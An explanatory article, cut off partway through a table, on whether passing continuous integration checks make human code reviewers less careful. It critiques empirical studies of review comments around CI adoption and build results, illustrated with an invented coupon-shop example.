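# How passing continuous integration checks change human code reviewer scrutiny

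## What does a passing check tell a code reviewer?

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the project's main code. Many teams that review code also use continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program and runs its tests each time someone proposes a change, then marks the change green if it passes or red if it fails. Reviewers therefore often open a change that is already green. They may read it as carefully as they would have without CI, focus on things the tests cannot cover, or read less.

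It is unclear how passing checks change a reviewer's scrutiny. One way to study this is to compare the amount of discussion in a project before and after it adopts CI, but a drop across the whole project does not show that a reviewer examined any particular change less because its checks had passed. The worry that this happens comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated signal instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. AI coding agents have made that worry more pressing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's change can arrive with a polished description and generated tests and still leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases and about who will maintain the code.

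### From submission to merge

Take an invented example. An online shop wants to accept percentage coupons. A developer writes the code on a separate branch, pushes it to the server and opens a pull request: a page that shows the proposed change line by line, together with its discussion and its test results, and that awaits a decision to merge the change into the main code. (GitLab, one of the big hosting services, calls this a merge request.)

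The push triggers the CI server, which builds the shop, runs the test suite and perhaps runs a style checker. Each of these automated jobs is a check and reports pass or fail. According to GitHub's *About status checks*, the checks run again for every push, so each result applies to one version of the code rather than permanently to the pull request. A project can also require certain checks to pass before anyone can merge the change.

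A passing check can influence a reviewer only if they see it before making up their mind, so the order of checks and review matters. Google's book chapter on its own review process describes "presubmits", which run when the author first sends out a change and can reject it before the reviewer gets an email. Elsewhere the order varies. *Unveiling the Relationship Between Continuous Integration and Code Review* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of ten closed-source projects and a focus group with four reviewers. One of the four said that reviewers sometimes have to wait for the build report before starting, and sometimes read whatever the developer has marked as complete, regardless of the state of the checks.

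The reviewer then reads the coupon code and comments on particular lines. The author replies and pushes a new version, which restarts the checks, and this repeats until the reviewer approves. At Google, reviewers approve with the words "looks good to me", and by default a change needs one such approval from another engineer.

### What the green mark establishes

All the shop's checks pass. The tests confirm that a 20 percent coupon reduces a 50-euro basket to 40 euros, that the shop refuses an expired coupon, and that a 100 percent coupon reduces the price to zero. No test enters two coupons, and the code calculates every discount from the original price. A customer who uses a 60 percent coupon and a 50 percent coupon on a 40-euro basket gets 24 euros off and then another 20 euros off, which brings the price to minus 4 euros.

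A passing check shows at most that the listed jobs ran on this version of the code and found no failure. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job also reports its status as "Success", even when the check is required, and anyone with write access to a project can set the state of any status check. A reviewer has to open the detailed results to see what ran.

The two-coupon case is untested behaviour, the most familiar gap. A coverage tool, which records the lines of code that the tests execute, would not reveal it, because a test with one coupon already executes every line of the loop that processes the customer's coupons. Oxymoronical's *Tests don't replace Code Review* (2024), a blog post by a Mozilla engineer, describes coverage figures as useful to track but rarely enough by themselves. It also lists cases that are hard to test at all, such as memory running out at a critical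 moment or a write to disk suddenly failing. Mozilla still reviews almost every patch, even though Firefox has so many automated tests that running them in full on a single machine would take nearly two months.

The requirement itself may also be wrong. Perhaps the shop's owners never meant customers to combine coupons. An author who misunderstood that would write the same mistake into the tests, which would pass because they agree with the code. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, has the reviewer ask whether the change does what the developer intended and, separately, whether what the developer intended is good for users. A test suite can help answer the first question but is little help with the second.

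Automated checks also mostly miss problems with design and maintainability. If the author has pasted the discount calculation into both the checkout page and the invoice page, both copies pass today, but someone could later correct one and forget the other. How much a pass shows about security depends on which jobs ran. A scanner can find known kinds of vulnerability, which one reviewer in Silva and colleagues' focus group thought human reviewers would hardly ever spot. But a scanner may well have no rule for detecting that the shop lets visitors guess coupon codes without limit.

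Faults of this sort occur in practice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company. They described subtly incorrect changes that may pass tests or builds and that take knowledge of the product to recognise. One developer recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke something in how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. A fault that gets past both the checks and the reviewer is called an escaped defect.

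The mark on a pull request is easy to confuse with a status badge, a small image that many projects put on their front page. GitHub's *Adding a workflow status badge* explains that, by default, the badge shows whether checks are passing on the project's default branch, which is normally the main code. It doesn't cover the coupon change while that change is waiting for review, so the badge can be red because of somebody else's mistake while the coupon change is green, or the other way round. How people react to a badge when they judge a project is therefore weak evidence about how reviewers treat a green pull request.

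### What reviewers add

Better tests could gradually take over the work of finding bugs, but code reviewers do other work too. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorting 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44 percent of programmers ranked it first, but only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects. Another 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts, and the next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of the change.

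Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned errors of logic, and most of the defects were simple ones such as corner cases. The two-coupon fault is of this kind. Reviewers catch such faults at least some of the time, but they could miss more of them if a passing check discourages them from looking.

Google's chapter goes further and says the company values review less for checking correctness than for checking that other engineers can understand the change, now and as the code grows. The reviewer is often the first person other than the author to try to understand it. Review also spreads knowledge and gives the team a sense of shared ownership. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a theory built from practitioners' online discussions, proposes that deeper review increases both. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) adds accountability to these benefits, since a tool can take over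 part of the evaluation but cannot bear responsibility for the result. In the shop, a reviewer who skims the coupon change may miss the negative price, and will also be of little help if the coupons stop working while the author is on holiday.

### How researchers measure scrutiny

Scrutiny, in what follows, means the effort a reviewer puts into finding what is wrong with a change. Nobody can observe that effort directly, so researchers rely on proxies. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, catalogued many of them from 139 papers. Five kinds of proxy bear on green marks:

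- Comments. Researchers count the remarks on a change, or count the changes that reviewers approved without any. The trouble is that a comment can be cheap. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees complained of colleagues who remarked on formatting and missed security problems in the same code.
- Review rounds, meaning cycles of feedback and revision. Authors also revise on their own initiative. In one study that Davila and Nunes cover, 10 to 22 percent of the changes made during review did not come from review comments.
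- Time, either from opening to merge or as a reading speed (some studies call a review hasty if it goes faster than 200 lines an hour). The clock keeps running while nobody is reading. Silva and colleagues measured review time from the creation of a merge request to its merge, and in at least seven of their ten projects it correlated strongly with how long the CI server took to finish.
- Defects found. A low number can mean a careless reviewer or a clean change, and outside an experiment with planted faults nobody knows how many there were to find.
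- The stated threshold for approval, which is what reviewers say they would need to see before accepting a change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of this kind with 239 practitioners. People do not always live up to their own standards, though: in Newman and colleagues' survey, 35 percent of respondents said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

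Several of these measures also change for reasons unrelated to checks. Davila and Nunes found that newcomers to a project tend to receive more comments than familiar authors, and that reviews finish sooner when the queue is short. If newcomers' changes also fail their checks more often, then failing changes will attract more comments than passing ones even if no reviewer looks at the results.

### Substitution and crowding out

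Before the shop had a CI server, the reviewer of the coupon change would have run the shop on her own machine, entered a 20 percent coupon and checked that 50 euros became 40. She would also have made an ordinary purchase to check that the new code had not broken the checkout. The tests now cover both on every push. If she stops doing these things by hand, the shop loses no protection. This is substitution, in which reviewers stop doing work that the checks now do equally well. Google reports a similar effect on a large scale, where static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and automated tests have reduced, but not removed, its need to rely on human reviewers for correctness.

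Crowding out happens when passing checks lead reviewers to skip work that the checks don't do. Suppose a reviewer who saw no check result would read the loop over the coupons and ask what happens when a customer enters two. When she sees that the checks passed, she assumes the arithmetic is correct and approves the change. No test covers two coupons, so neither she nor the checks catch a bug that makes the total negative, and the shop ends up owing customers money.

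Oxymoronical suggests that reviewers can mostly stop worrying about whether a change breaks well-tested functionality, as long as they do not assume that all functionality is well tested. This is sensible advice but harder to follow than it sounds, because the check mark is green whether the tests try two coupons or only one. A reviewer who has not read the tests cannot tell which work she can leave to them. How much she can safely leave also depends on how often tests like these catch this kind of fault.

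Substitution and crowding out can look identical to an observer, because in both cases the reviewer writes fewer comments and finishes sooner. Substitution may even improve the review if she spends the ten minutes she saved thinking about combined coupons, but a count of comments might not show that. An escaped defect does not prove crowding out either, since she might never have thought of two coupons even without the green mark. In that case the mark did no harm, and the defect escaped because the shop's tests had a gap and the reviewer missed it. Identifying crowding out requires knowing how she would have reviewed the same change without the mark.

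## Do reviewers discuss changes less after a project adopts automated checks?

In 685 GitHub projects, people discussed pull requests less after the project adopted Travis CI, then the most popular CI service on the site. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) found this by comparing comments from before and after adoption. Comments are the easiest proxy for scrutiny to collect because GitHub stores each one with its date.

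Discussion became shorter after projects adopted continuous integration (CI), although one might have expected it to turn to problems that no check can assess and stay as long. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021), which later applied the same method to a different tool, describes the fall in more detail. Both general comments on the pull request page and comments attached to particular lines of code decreased. The number of commits (saved sets of edits) that developers added after opening a pull request kept to its earlier trend. Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication, and called CI a "silent helper".

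The coupon shop shows how this could happen. Before the shop had a CI server, a reviewer might have written that a change broke the checkout page, and the author would have pushed a fix. With CI, a test fails, and the author reads the log and pushes the same fix. The pull request has one fewer comment but the same number of updates. However, the number of updates could also stay level if reviewers asked for fewer design improvements while failing checks forced more small repairs, so a steady number doesn't establish that the reviews were as good as before.

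### How large was the fall?

Khatami and Zaidman (2023), in *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development*, summarise the result of *The silent helper* as one fewer review comment per pull request on average. The abstract of *The silent helper* gives the direction of the change but no number, so this figure is second-hand and only a rough guide. If it is about right, the fall was large, because the typical merged pull request drew between zero and five comments in the two busy open-source projects that Wessel and colleagues plotted month by month, the programming language Julia and the web framework CakePHP.

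The 685 projects also had an unusual amount of discussion. A project needed more than 1,000 general comments on its pull requests to qualify, according to the notes that Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik published in *code_reviews*, the repository with the paper's code. In a small project where the typical pull request gets no comments, automated checks have no discussion to reduce.

The same repository contains a separate model for "effective" comments, meaning those that led to a code change. The distinction matters because a project loses little when people stop making comments that nobody acts on. The abstract reports only the overall fall in discussion.

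### How regression discontinuity works

The simplest estimate of CI's effect, the difference between the average number of comments in the year before adoption and the year after, can be misleading because discussion may already have been falling for years. Perhaps the contributors had got to know each other and had less to explain. The estimate would then include a decline that began before the project adopted CI.

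Regression discontinuity design deals with this by estimating the old trend and looking for a break in it at the moment of adoption. Zhao, Serebrenik and colleagues, in *The Impact of Continuous Integration on Other Software Development Practices*, brought the method to research on software projects, and the comment studies follow them. Applied to comments, the equation is:

comments = α + β · time + γ · adopted + δ · months since adoption + η · controls + ε

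Each observation is one month in one project. The terms work as follows:

- α is the starting level.
- β is the trend before adoption, in comments per month.
- "Adopted" is 0 in every month before adoption and 1 in every month after it, so γ is the jump at that moment.
- "Months since adoption" stays at 0 until adoption and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. δ is therefore the change of slope, and the trend after adoption is β + δ.
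- The controls are other things that affect comments, such as how many pull requests people opened that month, and η stands for their effects.
- ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

Suppose the coupon shop's reviewers start out at 6 comments per pull request, and the number falls by 0.1 a month as the team settles in. The shop adopts CI after month 12. Comments immediately drop by an extra 0.5 (γ = −0.5), and from then on they fall by a further 0.05 a month (δ = −0.05). Leaving out the controls, the model gives:

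| Month | Comments if the old trend had continued | Comments with CI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8 | not yet adopted |
| 13 | 4.7 | 4.15 |
| 24 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The average fell from 5.35 comments per pull request in the first year to about 3.3 in the second, a drop of about two. The old trend accounts for 1.2 of those comments, and CI for only 0.8.

Both studies described below use the median number of comments per month, so that one very long argument can't distort the figure. They leave out the 30 days around adoption, when people are still setting the tool up. They also take the logarithm of the comment count, so the coefficients describe approximate percentage changes. A jump of 0.02 is a rise of about 2 percent, however many comments a project usually gets. Each project and each programming language has its own baseline.

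These results depend on the assumption that the old trend would have continued if the project had not adopted the tool. That assumption is harder to defend here than in the method's first use, in 1960, when Thistlethwaite and Campbell compared students who had scored just above and just below the cut-off for an award. Those students were nearly interchangeable, since a difference of a mark or two was mostly luck. A software project, however, chooses its own adoption date, and may choose it because something else is changing. Many statisticians would call the software version an interrupted time series and reserve the name "regression discontinuity" for cases with a cut-off score.

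### Code review bots

A code review bot is a program with its own GitHub account that comments on pull requests. The bots that Wessel and colleagues studied mostly report test coverage. One of them, Codecov, comments right after all the tests have passed, listing the change in coverage and the files affected. Its comment gives more information than a green check mark but appears at a similar point in the review.

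When projects adopted a bot, comments on accepted pull requests rose by about 2.3 percent, then declined by about 0.2 percent a month relative to the earlier trend. Comments on rejected pull requests dropped by 2.5 percent at adoption, and their trend did not change after that. These estimates come from a regression on 1,194 projects, with a year of data on each side of adoption and the bots' own comments excluded. The researchers had first studied Julia and CakePHP, and they predicted that comments would rise in other projects because they had risen in CakePHP on both accepted and rejected pull requests. The regression did not support that prediction.

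Wessel and colleagues summarize this as a decrease in communication, which is true of the slope but exaggerates the effect. A rise of 2.3 percent that wears off at 0.2 percent a month takes almost a year to disappear. For nearly the whole period that the data cover, the model therefore predicts slightly more comments on accepted pull requests than it would without a bot. The effects are also tiny compared with other influences on discussion. How long a pull request stayed open explained more than two thousand times as much of the variation in comments as the jump and the change of slope combined.

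The model also controls for how long pull requests stayed open and how many commits they contained, but for accepted pull requests, the bots increased both at adoption. If a bot makes pull requests take longer, and longer ones attract more comments, the regression attributes those extra comments to duration instead of the bot. It therefore estimates the change in discussion among pull requests with the same duration and number of commits, which can differ from the overall change in discussion.

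The interviews are more informative about how a bot might reduce comments. Wessel and colleagues told 12 developers the regression results and asked them for possible reasons. The question was leading because it invited them to explain the results rather than doubt them, but eight also said they had seen less communication in their own projects. One recalled a maintainer who always had to point out missing tests until the bot began doing it. Another had noticed that people argue less about whether tests are necessary when a bot asks for them. A third suspected that developers can become "a bit overdependent on bots" and trust them too much.

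The maintainer who stopped asking for tests is a clear case of substitution, and too much trust would lead to crowding out. The interviews can't show how common either is. One developer found that the coverage tool instead led to longer discussions, because he had to ask other engineers what kind of test would meet its requirements.

### GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions runs automated tasks in response to events, such as someone opening a pull request. GitHub made it available to everyone in November 2019. Projects use it to run tests, but also to publish new versions, deploy websites or greet first-time contributors.

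In *GitHub Actions*, Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2023) looked at the 5,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub and found that 1,489 had adopted GitHub Actions. They had enough data on 662 of these to compare the year before adoption with the year after. Comments on accepted pull requests increased after adoption, while comments on rejected ones decreased.

They also repeated the analysis for the four most popular categories of actions, including CI. In projects that used a CI action, they detected no change in discussion of accepted pull requests, but the trend for rejected ones turned sharply downwards.

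The table shows their estimates beside those from the bot study. The last column adds the jump to twelve months of the change in trend, to estimate how much the project differs from what the model predicts without the tool.

| What the project adopted | Pull requests | Jump in comments at adoption | Change in monthly trend | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review bot | accepted | +2.3% | −0.2% | about 0 |
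| Code review bot | rejected | −2.5% | none detected | about −2% |
| Any GitHub Action | accepted | −2.3% | +0.6% | about +5% |
| Any GitHub Action | rejected | +3.4% | −1.8% | about −17% |
| CI action | accepted | none detected | none detected | none detected |
| CI action | rejected | none detected | −2.7% | roughly −27% |

The amount of discussion changed substantially only in rejected pull requests after projects adopted GitHub Actions. This result is of limited use for judging whether checks make reviewers careless, because escaped defects come from pull requests that reviewers accept. For accepted pull requests, the two studies found differences of a few percent, in opposite directions, and neither found a drop close to one comment per pull request.

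### Why do the results differ?

This is probably partly because the tools do different jobs. A coverage bot automates one specific comment that maintainers used to write by hand. GitHub Actions covers 27 categories of task, and there is no obvious reason why automatic deployment would reduce discussion of a pull request.

The projects also differed in whether they had used CI before. For many that adopted Travis CI, it was the first service to test their pull requests on a server. Cassee and colleagues recorded whether this was true of each project, using signs such as the check results attached to old commits. GitHub Actions, by contrast, often replaced an existing CI service. Reviewers in those projects had already been seeing check results for years, so a study of that switch can't show much about what happens when checks first appear.

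The CI category in the later study also doesn't show which projects run tests, because it follows the labels that publishers give their actions in GitHub's marketplace. Many test setups need actions that prepare a machine to run JavaScript or Python code, and those actions are labeled "utilities". So a project can have a full set of automated tests without using any action from the CI category. I would therefore treat the null result for accepted pull requests in that category as weak evidence about CI itself.

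Projects also merged more pull requests and rejected fewer after adopting a code review bot, but merged fewer and rejected more after adopting GitHub Actions. These shifts alone can change the typical number of comments in each group. Suppose a project rejects five pull requests in a month, with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 comments, so the median is 6. It then adopts automated tests. The next month it rejects five similar pull requests with the same numbers of comments, plus two that fail the tests and that a maintainer closes without commenting. The median falls to 4, even though reviewers discussed the five similar pull requests as much as before. One developer interviewed by Wessel and colleagues described this behaviour, saying that if a pull request fails its tests and lowers coverage, maintainers won't bother with it and will just reject it.

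Bots may also have inflated the comment count in the GitHub Actions study. The bot study explicitly excludes comments by bots. The GitHub Actions study calls its measure "human conversation", but its definition of the comment count doesn't mention excluding bots, and it warns that accounts shared by a person and a program are hard to identify. If the count included some automatic messages, part of the rise in comments on accepted pull requests would come from bots.

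### Did the checks cause the change?

Even a clear break in the trend at adoption would have several possible explanations.

Another possible explanation for a decline in discussion is that projects mature. The regression accounts for this only as a straight-line trend. If discussion was already falling at an increasing rate, a line fitted to the first year will be too flat, and the steeper decline in the second year will look like an effect of the tool. In their GitHub Actions study, Wessel and colleagues checked for this kind of problem with placebo tests, rerunning the model with false adoption dates. Similar breaks at those dates would have made the break at the real date weak evidence of an effect. They report that the tests supported their results.

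Placebo dates don't help if something else changed at the same time as the real adoption. A team that sets up a CI server may well add a style checker and a coverage tool in the same month, and the regression can't separate their effects. In the bot study, Wessel and colleagues removed projects that had adopted more than one of the bots they knew about, but acknowledged that other automation could have affected the results. The problem is harder to avoid with GitHub Actions, since the median adopter used four different actions and one used 46.

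Outside events can also coincide with adoption. The GitHub Actions data extend to about two years after the feature's launch, and each project needed a year of use to qualify, so most of the 662 projects must have adopted it in roughly its first year. The "after" period for nearly all of them therefore includes part of 2020, when the pandemic changed how much time people spent at their computers and how they worked together. Much of the influence of such an event cancels out when adoption dates are spread over many years, because it affects some projects before adoption and others after it, but these dates may have been too close together for that.

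Reviewers may also have been busier. If CI attracts more pull requests and the number of reviewers stays the same, each pull request will get less attention, whether or not its checks pass. This would in a sense still be an effect of CI, but it would not come from reviewers trusting passing checks. Both studies by Wessel and colleagues control for the number of pull requests opened each month, which should remove some of this effect.

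Some of the discussion may also have moved elsewhere. The studies count comments on pull requests, which would fall if conversations shifted to a forum or chat channel, however carefully people were reading the code. Of the 5,000 repositories that Wessel and colleagues examined for the GitHub Actions study, 897 had switched on GitHub Discussions, a forum feature that did not exist when they collected the data for an earlier version of the study. They also found developers talking about GitHub Actions on the chat service Discord.

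### What a control group can change

The best protection against most of these problems is a control group of similar projects that never adopted the tool. If discussion in those projects falls as much over the same years, the tool probably didn't cause the decline. The Travis CI study has no such group because all 685 of its projects used Travis, and both studies by Wessel and colleagues also follow only projects that adopted the tool being studied.

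In 2018, Bernardo, da Costa and Kulesza studied a related question, whether CI helps projects release accepted pull requests to users sooner. They compared 87 projects before and after adoption. Only 51.3 percent delivered pull requests faster with CI, and 71.3 percent had merged them faster before adopting it.

Guo and Leitner (2019), in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, suspected that this comparison was unreliable because delivery times might drift over a project's life anyway and there was no control group. Both problems also apply to comparisons of comments. They repeated the original analysis on the same data and got figures within 5.5 percentage points of the originals. They then used regression discontinuity to look for drift in delivery times and found no clear evidence of it. Delivery time depended most on when in the release cycle a change came in, since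 a change merged just after a release has to wait for the next one, with or without CI.

Guo and Leitner then collected 54 new projects that had adopted CI and 28 that, as far as they could tell, never had. The results for the new adopters differed from the original results by up to 14 percentage points, and those for the projects without CI differed by 10 to 16 points. Projects that had never used CI therefore resembled the original sample almost as closely as the new CI projects did. Guo and Leitner concluded that CI doesn't strongly influence delivery times.

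The control group did support another finding, that projects handled more pull requests per release after adopting CI, because it showed no such increase over time. A control group can therefore strengthen one result of a before-and-after comparison and weaken another. It is hard to predict which, so the fall in comments after projects adopted Travis CI might or might not hold up against one. The increase in pull requests also makes it more plausible that reviewers comment less because they are busier and have less time for each change.

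My reading aside, 28 projects is a small group, and it may be an odd one.

Guo and Leitner had trouble finding popular projects that had never used CI, and projects that have never used it may also review code differently from the rest.

### Adopting checks is different from passing them

Even with a good control group, studies of this kind would measure what happens when a project adopts a tool, not how reviewers respond when a given change passes, because the monthly figures combine pull requests that passed at the first attempt, those that failed and needed repairs, and those that never passed.

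Suppose the coupon shop receives ten pull requests a month. Before it adopts CI, seven of them work and get 3 comments each. The other three break something and get 6 comments each, half of them about the breakage, so the average is 3.9 comments. After the shop adopts CI, developers see the failing tests and fix the three broken changes before anyone reviews them. Reviewers now leave 3 comments on every pull request, and the average falls to 3.0.

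This is a fall of nearly one comment per pull request, about the size that Khatami and Zaidman attribute to the Travis CI study. It comes entirely from faults that the tests caught before reviewers did. Reviewers comment on the seven working changes exactly as much as they did without a green mark.

The average amount of discussion across a project could also stay stable while reviewers paid less and less attention to passing changes. This could happen if they wrote less on those changes and more on failing ones, for example to help newcomers understand the test results.

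Telling these situations apart requires data on individual changes and the results of their checks. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2017) uses such data from 578,000 automated builds.

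## Does a passing build change how that particular change is reviewed?

In Rahman and Roy's data, people commented on passed and failed builds about equally often. Rahman and Roy nevertheless concluded that passed builds encourage more code review than failed ones, whereas the fall in discussion after projects adopt CI would suggest that they encourage less.

### Comments on passed and failed builds

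The builds come from TravisTorrent, a public dataset that Beller, Gousios and Zaidman (2017) assembled by joining Travis CI's build logs to GitHub's records for 1,359 Ruby or Java projects. Rahman and Roy kept only the builds that belonged to a pull request. They counted a build as reviewed if the dataset listed at least one comment with it, which was true of 40 percent.

A build on Travis CI can pass, fail (usually because a test failed or the code didn't compile), or "error", which means that it broke during setup before the tests began. Someone can also cancel it. Rahman and Roy published the number of builds with each result, and how many of those had comments, but not the percentages. Dividing one count by the other gives the last column here:

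| Build result | Builds | Builds with comments | Share with comments (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41.3% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 27,262 | 34.5% |
| Canceled | 3,984 | 1,368 | 34.3% |

Most builds with comments are passed builds, mainly because 69 percent of all builds pass. This majority does not by itself show that passing makes a build more likely to receive comments.

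Rahman and Roy's correlation analysis has a similar weakness. For every project and every pull request, they counted the builds with each result and the commits that people had commented on. The number of passed builds correlated most strongly with the number of reviewed commits. But busy projects have more passed builds and more reviewed commits, so the two counts would rise together even if reviewers never looked at build results. They also found that the quarter of projects that built most often averaged 1.50 comments per build, against 0.84 in the quarter that built least often. This comparison is between projects, so it doesn't show how people in either group respond to a pass.

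The paper's main statistical support is a chi-squared test of whether a build's result is independent of whether the build has comments. The test compares the actual counts with those expected if the share of builds with comments were the same for every result. Rahman and Roy ran it on all 231,829 builds with comments and an equally large random sample of builds without. The p-value was tiny (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), so the shares almost certainly aren't all equal.

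The test does not show which build result differs from the others, in which direction, or by how much, but the published counts allow an estimate if we assume that the random sample had the same mix of results as the builds it came from. The chi-squared statistic is then about 1,070, and roughly four fifths of it comes from errored builds, which have comments less often than the others. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is only about 0.05. With so many builds, even a very weak association produces a tiny p-value.

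The gap of 0.3 percentage points between passed and failed builds could easily be chance (p is about 0.09), even with almost half a million builds. Even this calculation overstates the precision of the data, because it treats every build as separate evidence when builds of the same pull request have much in common. The dataset also has one row per job rather than per build, and Beller and colleagues give the example of a build of the web framework Ruby on Rails that had 30 jobs. Rahman and Roy don't mention combining such rows.

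### The comments came before the results

A more basic problem with the table is that the comments listed with a build are older than its result. Beller and colleagues calculated their figures as of the moment a developer made the commit that triggered the build. Rahman and Roy explain that a build's comment count generally covers the time between the previous build and the current one.

Suppose a reviewer at the coupon shop asks on Monday what happens when a customer enters two coupons, and the author pushes a fix on Tuesday that passes. The dataset lists Monday's question with Tuesday's pass, although the pass can't have prompted the question. Likewise, errored builds can't have discouraged reviewers from commenting. A more likely explanation for the fewer comments is that setup problems are common in projects, or at stages of a pull request, where people don't comment much anyway.

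To account for timing, Rahman and Roy ran a second analysis that matched comments to the result of the previous build. The number of comments changed from one build to the next in 8,870 of 31,648 pull requests. The previous build had passed in 5,677 of these cases, failed in 2,316 and errored in 812. They took this to confirm that passed builds trigger the most review.

Failed builds preceded a disproportionate share of the changes in commenting. They preceded 26 percent of the changes but were only 16 percent of all builds, while passed builds preceded 64 percent and were 69 percent of all builds. This comparison is rough because a build can precede another only if someone pushes again, which is more likely after a failure. The right denominator would be the number of pull requests in which a passed or failed build was followed by another, which the paper doesn't give.

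The changes in comment counts offer some support for Rahman and Roy's conclusion. After a passed build, the number of comments rose in 4,235 pull requests and fell in 1,788, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. After a failed build, it rose in 1,542 and fell in 826, or 1.9 to 1. The paper describes the falls as comments being "removed", but if each count covers only the time between two builds, a fall probably means that people wrote fewer comments than in the previous interval, not that they deleted any. Discussion therefore increased a little more often after a pass than after a failure. Passing may encourage reviewers, or they may just have been waiting for the tests to finish.

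This method leaves out the final reading of a passing change, where crowding out would do the most harm because any defect the reviewer misses then goes into the main code. A comment enters the dataset only when another build begins. If a reviewer opens a passing pull request, asks one question, gets a good answer and merges the change, the dataset omits her question. It also has no record of her review if she merges without asking anything.

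Rahman and Roy also trained models to predict whether new comments would follow a build. The best model was right 64 percent of the time on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. According to the abstract, it identified 64 percent of the builds that triggered new reviews, but the results give that figure as 50 percent. Every model also used the number of existing comments, so we can't tell from their accuracy how much the build result contributed.

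### Build results and merge decisions

There is better evidence that build results affect whether a pull request is merged. For *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration* (2019), Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues analysed 64,865 pull request discussions from 69 open-source projects, read 857 of them closely and surveyed 13 developers. Projects were more likely to merge pull requests whose builds had passed, and the surveyed developers confirmed this, but other factors in the development process influenced the decision more.

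*Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) statistically modeled pull request decisions across a large and varied set of GitHub projects. The best predictor of the decision was whether the same person submitted the pull request and decided on it, which alone explained more than 30 percent of the variance. Build results became relatively more important in pull requests that used CI, and CI appeared to take over some of the role that comments play in the decision.

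Review comments may have lost influence because failing tests now give warnings that used to come from reviewers. But comments would also lose influence if reviewers saw a passing build and stopped raising problems that tests can't detect. A model that predicts merges can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Reviewers would merge a larger share of passing changes than failing ones even if they read every line of both. Failing changes are more likely to be broken, and a project that requires its checks to pass won't normally merge them. A higher merge rate for passing changes therefore isn't evidence of careless review.

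The developers surveyed by Zampetti and colleagues said a project can merge a change despite a failed build, for instance when the only problem is a few minor static analysis warnings, or when someone opens a new pull request to deal with the failure. Someone has to find out why the build failed before making that decision. A passing build gives them no similar reason to open the log, even though the log may show that the tests ran little of the changed code.

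The discussions also showed that CI creates extra work, as developers in many pull requests had to solve difficult configuration problems. This affects any study that uses comments to measure review, because ten messages about why the server can't install a database count as ten comments even if none of the people who wrote them read the code under review.

### Ten company projects

Silva and colleagues calculated 32 measures for 942 merge requests from their ten closed-source projects, including the number of successful and failed builds and four different counts of comments. They then looked for strong correlations, meaning a Spearman coefficient (which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1) above 0.6 or below −0.6.

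The published list of strong correlations includes none with comment counts, so neither build outcomes nor the CI server's workload and running time were strongly related to the amount of discussion in any project. A correlation of 0.3 between failed builds and comments would still be interesting, but it would be too weak to appear on the list.

Silva and colleagues analysed how build outcomes related to review time in ten projects, individually and together. Merge requests with more failed builds took longer to review in three of these analyses (coefficients from 0.62 to 0.79), and those with more successful jobs also took longer in three (0.70 to 0.81). They write that successful jobs went with shorter reviews, but the coefficients are positive. The simplest explanation for both results is that a long review involves more pushes, and each push runs more jobs, some of which pass and some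 of which fail.

These measures are totals for the whole merge request. They don't record whether the latest build had passed when a reviewer opened the page, so they can't show how she responded to the result. For the same reason, the correlations with discussion would be hard to interpret even if they had been strong.

The focus group offers more evidence on how reviewers use a result. One of the four participants said that slow pipelines make people unsure about reviewing code early, since it might not pass its tests. For this reviewer, a pass is partly a sign that the review is worth starting. Another said that a successful pipeline helps but that reviewing is still a challenge in itself. The session lasted about an hour and covered delays, bad CI practices, and the benefits and difficulties of combining CI with review, but participants were not asked whether people read a change less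 carefully after it passes.

### Why build records can't isolate the effect of a pass

Even if a dataset recorded which build result the reviewer saw when writing each comment, it would still mix the effect of that result with several other effects. Some of these make passing changes look more discussed, and some less.

Passing changes look more discussed when reviewers wait for the checks to pass before starting. Suppose the shop's reviewer always waits. The first version of the coupon change fails, so she ignores it. The author fixes it, the second version passes, and she leaves the same three comments she would have made without any checks. The record has no comments after the failure and three after the pass. Now suppose the pass also reassures her about the arithmetic, so she leaves out her question about two coupons. The record still has more comments after the pass, two instead of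 none. A researcher could conclude that passing encourages review, even though it led her to leave out her most important comment.

Authors who repair failures quickly add to this. If the author pushes a fix ten minutes after a test fails, nobody has had time to comment on the failing version, and the discussion takes place on the passing one. But the repaired version also has fewer faults, which leaves reviewers less to point out. The net effect depends on whether reviewers would have read the failing version at all. Passing versions will look more discussed in a team that always waits for test results, but may well look less discussed in a team that reviews while the tests are still running.

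Differences between easy and hard changes make passing ones look less discussed. Suppose the shop receives 80 small text corrections and 20 changes to its pricing code. Reviewers comment on 20 percent of the corrections and 80 percent of the pricing changes, whatever the build result:

| | Passed | Passed, with comments | Failed | Failed, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corrections | 75 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
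| Pricing changes | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
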